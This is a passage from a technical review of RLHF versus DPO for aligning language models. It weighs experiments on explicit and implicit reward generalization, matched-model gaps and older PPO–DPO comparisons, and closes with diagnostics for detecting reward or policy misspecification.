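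Shi and colleagues read this as support for their sparse-reward theorem. The experiment shows that an explicit reward can be learned from less data than an implicit one, but they didn't measure whether the reward was sparse, so it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason. Another group found a different reason and tested it.

### Why implicit rewards generalize differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The table gives the share of test pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over the models and three seeds.

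| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chat comparisons | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| 2,000 chat comparisons | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| 2,000 chat comparisons | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| 1,000 maths comparisons | New maths solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 maths comparisons | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
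| 1,000 maths comparisons | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Both kinds of reward fitted more than 99% of the training labels, with roughly equal loss, so the gap arose on new responses and underfitting can't explain it. But equal fit doesn't prove that the implicit reward class contains the true reward, because a network with a billion parameters can fit 2,000 labels whether or not it could represent the preferences behind them.

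Razin and colleagues trace the gap to the way each reward depends on tokens. In the simplest case, responses are one token long, the hidden layers are fixed, and the language model has one output vector for each token. The implicit reward difference between two tokens then depends only on how their vectors have changed. Training on a pair changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training therefore keep an implicit reward difference of zero, and the model ranks them at chance accuracy however long it trains. An explicit reward model instead applies one set of weights to the hidden state of the whole response, so what it learns from "yes" can carry over to "certainly" if their hidden states are similar.

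Another version of the experiment used full training and longer responses. Models learned to prefer four phrasings of agreement to four phrasings of disagreement, and both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance.

This mechanism fits the finite-sample results better than the misspecification results. With fixed hidden layers, Llama-3.2-1B has about 262 million output weights (128,000 vectors of 2,048 numbers each), while the explicit reward has 2,048. RLHF gains when it places a correct restriction on the reward that the policy class lacks, in this case that responses with similar hidden states deserve similar rewards. Enough labels covering every token would close the gap in this simple case. The restriction can also be unhelpful,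 which may be why the chat-trained implicit reward did better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave that reversal to future work.

They criticize the sparse-reward theorem because, in their view, it needs a nonstandard reward model and an estimator tailored to one particular reward. Their own theorem also rests on strong assumptions, but they tested its prediction directly by rewording responses while keeping the meaning.

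Their results are limited evidence about DPO because they measured how well rewards rank given responses and didn't compare trained policies. As the section on small reward classes showed, a reward that predicts choices less well can still lead to a better policy.

### A gap between matched models

Swamy and colleagues did compare policies. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,900 human comparisons. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same comparisons. For the second stage of RLHF, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. They call this online DPO, but it is closer to two-stage RLHF with DPO as the optimizer, because it uses no new human labels and only one batch of samples from the starting policy.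 Since both methods use DPO as the optimizer, differences between PPO and DPO can't explain any gap between them.

RLHF beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as judge. The standard error of a win rate on the 600 test posts is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The matched-class theorem predicts no gap, even on a finite dataset, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain the result by itself. Scarce data matter only indirectly, because they leave many rewards that fit the labels almost equally well. The details of training then determine which one each method learns. A real gap therefore means that the reward classes did not match or that at least one stage did not reach the optimum the theorem assumes. Either is possible here. The networks matched, but as explained earlier, that does not make the two reward classes equal.

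The two fits also used different training settings. The reward model used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000003, while DPO used batches of 128 and a tenth of that rate. One pass through the data therefore gave the reward model about 1,450 updates and DPO about 730. The two learning rates are not directly comparable because the models produce different outputs. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for DPO because it gave much better policies, but that rate could have left the implicit reward underfitted. On held-out comparisons, the reward model predicted raters' choices better than two implicit rewards trained at the lower rate. Of those two, DPO's implicit reward did worse than the one without a reference policy.

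The second stage also departs from the theorem. Human labels for similar summaries often conflict, but a reward model's ranking of 25 summaries is always consistent. Running DPO on these rankings therefore brings back the problem of one-sided labels, which keep pushing the policy in the same direction until training stops.

In one variant, Swamy and colleagues started the second stage from the finished DPO policy and measured the KL penalty from there. If each stage is exact and uses the same reward, the policy after the first is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and after the second to

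$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\cdot e^{r/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

The extra stage has the same effect as halving beta. In the example of A and B with an even reference and a beta of 0.5, it raises the probability of A from 88% to 98% without any improvement in the reward. A judge who looks only at the quality of summaries would prefer the policy that chooses A 98% of the time.

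This can't be the full explanation. Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies without GPT-4o, using the likelihood of the data together with a KL penalty, and the extra stage improved that score too. If offline DPO had already maximized this score, more training could not have raised it. So either the offline policy had not reached the optimum, or it had fitted the training labels in a way that generalized poorly.

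Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the pairs matters. They replaced the human dataset, which compares summaries from many different policies, with pairs from the supervised starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. RLHF from that starting model then only matched offline DPO. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because the two methods agree for small updates when the pairs come from the reference policy. But the experiment changed the labels as well as the pairs. GPT-4o is probably more consistent than a crowd of raters, and it also judged the final summaries. Separating the effects would require changing the pairs and the labels one at a time.

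### Does a simple reward explain it?

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap with their hypothesis about simple rewards, after trying to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely changed the win rate, so the gap probably doesn't come from a lack of samples there. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easy.

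They then predicted that the gap would vanish where the reward is no simpler than the policy, and tested this on two tasks. When models wrote two-word summaries, the second stage improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. That fits the hypothesis, but also the token-level theory, since each token in such a short response affects few later ones.

In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, and the second stage gave no improvement. This is weaker evidence because neither model sees the human-written summary, so even a very large reward model could not compute the score on a new post. A poor reward model would remove RLHF's advantage whether or not the reward was simple.

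Two other results count against the hypothesis, or at least limit it. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, but an advantage from faster learning should eventually shrink with more data. They reply that they may have far too little data to see it shrink, and that the learned rewards could become more complicated as data accumulate. Both are possible, but a small policy class would also produce a flat gap.

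The other result comes from Razin and colleagues, who trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles. These are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit reward, yet the same model generated no valid routes. An implicit reward only has to make valid routes more likely than they were under the reference model, so they can remain very rare. The difficulty of generating good responses therefore does not explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that it may still explain differences between trained policies.

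### The older comparisons

Shi and colleagues also reinterpret several published comparisons as support for their theorems. The oldest is from the original DPO paper, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which was initialized from GPT-2-large and trained for three epochs.

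That can't be the full explanation, because the reward model was as large as the policy, and DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores as its reward. If RLHF has the true reward and optimizes it exactly, no policy in the same class can achieve a higher reward at the same KL divergence. The theory therefore implies that PPO failed to find the best policy.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found the opposite ranking. PPO consistently outperformed DPO once they normalized PPO's reward signal, used large batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. A ranking that depends on such choices is weak evidence about model classes. The moving reference also changes the target, much as the second stage did above, because the policy can move further for the same penalty.

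Shi and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that RLHF beats DPO when the reward is perfect and the policy class is too small. The tasks included safe dialogue and APPS, a set of programming problems. Shi and colleagues inferred from the result that the policy class was too small, but a perfect reward would favour RLHF even with a sufficient policy class, because RLHF can use it to score any number of new responses while DPO has a limited number of comparisons.

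Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* because they varied the reward model. With policies from the Tulu 2 family, larger reward models improved PPO's results on maths by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere. The theory predicts the maths result when reward error limits RLHF. The small differences elsewhere could mean that the policy was the limiting factor, or that the benchmarks were too insensitive to show a gain.

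The choice of method mattered less than the data in that study. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the gain from better preference data at 8% and the gain from replacing DPO with PPO at 2.5%. It attributes the mixed record to coverage, with DPO doing well when the comparisons are diverse and PPO doing well when the policy has to explore beyond them. This explanation fits the outcomes, but confirming it would require measuring coverage in each experiment.

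Recent evidence still points to a modest advantage for PPO in dialogue. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of PPO and DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's response won in 42% of cases, DPO's won in 30%, and the rest were ties. These figures alone don't show whether PPO's advantage comes from a better reward or better optimization.

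### Which gaps the theory explains

The table sorts the results by whether anyone controlled or measured the condition that the explanation needs.

| Measured gap | Proposed cause | Evidence for the cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF gains on online DPO as rewards grow (Shi and colleagues) | Saturated preference probabilities | Reward scale varied directly | Fits the theory |
| Larger reward models improve PPO on maths (Ivison and colleagues) | Less reward error | Reward model size varied directly | Fits the theory |
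| Explicit rewards rank reworded responses better (Razin and colleagues) | A useful restriction on the reward | Wording varied with meaning fixed | Fits the finite-sample results |
| Online DPO beats RLHF with a frozen reward model (Shi and colleagues) | Reward class too small | Layers frozen, but labels also differed | Fits if the labels were not the cause |
| Reward models need fewer comparisons (Shi and colleagues) | Sparse reward | None | Fits only if the reward was sparse |
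| RLHF beats DPO with matched networks (Swamy and colleagues) | Simple reward | Indirect, from two other tasks | Fits only if rewards are simpler than policies |
| DPO beats PPO on film reviews (Rafailov and colleagues) | Weak reward model | PPO lost even with the true reward | Outside the theory: optimization |
| PPO beats DPO after tuning (Xu, Fu and colleagues) | Policy class too small | None | Outside the theory: tuning |

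The improvements that Gopalan and colleagues measured with AuxDPO don't appear in the table because they had no two-stage baseline.

Fresh labels explain other gaps. As shown earlier, either method can use them, and they also help correctly specified models, so an improvement from fresh labels is not a sign of misspecification.

Response length is another cause that the theorems leave out. They define value by the true reward, while most experiments use a judge who may prefer longer answers. DPO is also sensitive to length because its implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over tokens. With a beta of 0.1, raising each token's log-probability by 0.02 adds 0.1 to the implicit reward of a 50-token response and 1 to that of a 500-token response. Swamy and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens, which limits the problem, but they asked the judge to consider coverage, and a longer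 summary can cover more.

Training on automatically checked answers is a different problem. A program tests the code or compares the final answer with a known one, so there are no raters, no Bradley–Terry model and no reward class to misspecify. Liu and colleagues list this as an extension separate from two-stage RLHF and DPO. The success of reinforcement learning on such tasks shows that it works well with accurate rewards, but is not evidence of how accurately a reward model can learn from comparisons.

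### How to diagnose misspecification in a real run

Developers can start by fitting the reward model and DPO to increasing numbers of comparisons and plotting each one's loss on the same held-out pairs. If the two curves approach each other, the gap comes from estimation error. If one levels off higher, its model class may be too small. Training for longer and then enlarging the network would help distinguish a small class from poor optimization.

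Developers need several labels for the same pair to measure how far either curve is from the lowest possible loss. Repeated labels on all three pairs of a triangle also test the Bradley–Terry model, though the test needs a correction for noise. If raters prefer one response 73% of the time in each pair, sampling noise with 20 labels per pair adds about 0.76 to the squared sum of log-odds around the triangle, compared with a true value of 1 in the earlier example without a cycle.

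A best-of-$N$ test evaluates the learned reward separately from the policy stage. Developers sample one set of responses, select the response that each reward scores highest, and ask raters to compare the selected responses. Swamy and colleagues ran this test with explicit and implicit rewards. As $N$ grew, the rewards' ranking in the test came to match their ranking on held-out comparisons.

Testing the policy class takes a reward that developers can compute, such as the learned reward itself. By the closed form in the first section, the best unrestricted policy for a reward $r$ satisfies

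$$r(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the response, so developers can sample several responses to one prompt and check whether the left-hand side is constant. When it varies only slightly, its variance divided by $2\beta$ approximates the loss in regularized value for that reward. For example, a standard deviation of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$ would mean a loss of about 0.0125. Larger variation means the class is too small or training has not finished.

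This check can miss good responses that the policy has stopped producing. In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, RLHF's policy at a beta of 0.1 almost always produces $y_1$, so the left-hand side doesn't vary across its own samples, even though dropping $y_2$ lowers the objective by about 0.07. Samples from the reference policy reveal the problem, because the left-hand side is 0.89 for $y_1$ and 2.89 for $y_2$.

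Developers can also test DPO by having the same raters label response pairs from a different model on the same prompts. With plenty of data and a large enough implicit reward class, DPO should learn the same policy from any pairs that connect all the responses. If the policy changes substantially, the class is probably too small. The same test works for RLHF's reward model.

Developers should collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and test how well the reward model predicts them. Errors there matter most, because users will see those responses. Reporting each policy's KL divergence and average response length along with its win rate would also show whether one method won by moving further from the reference or by writing longer responses.
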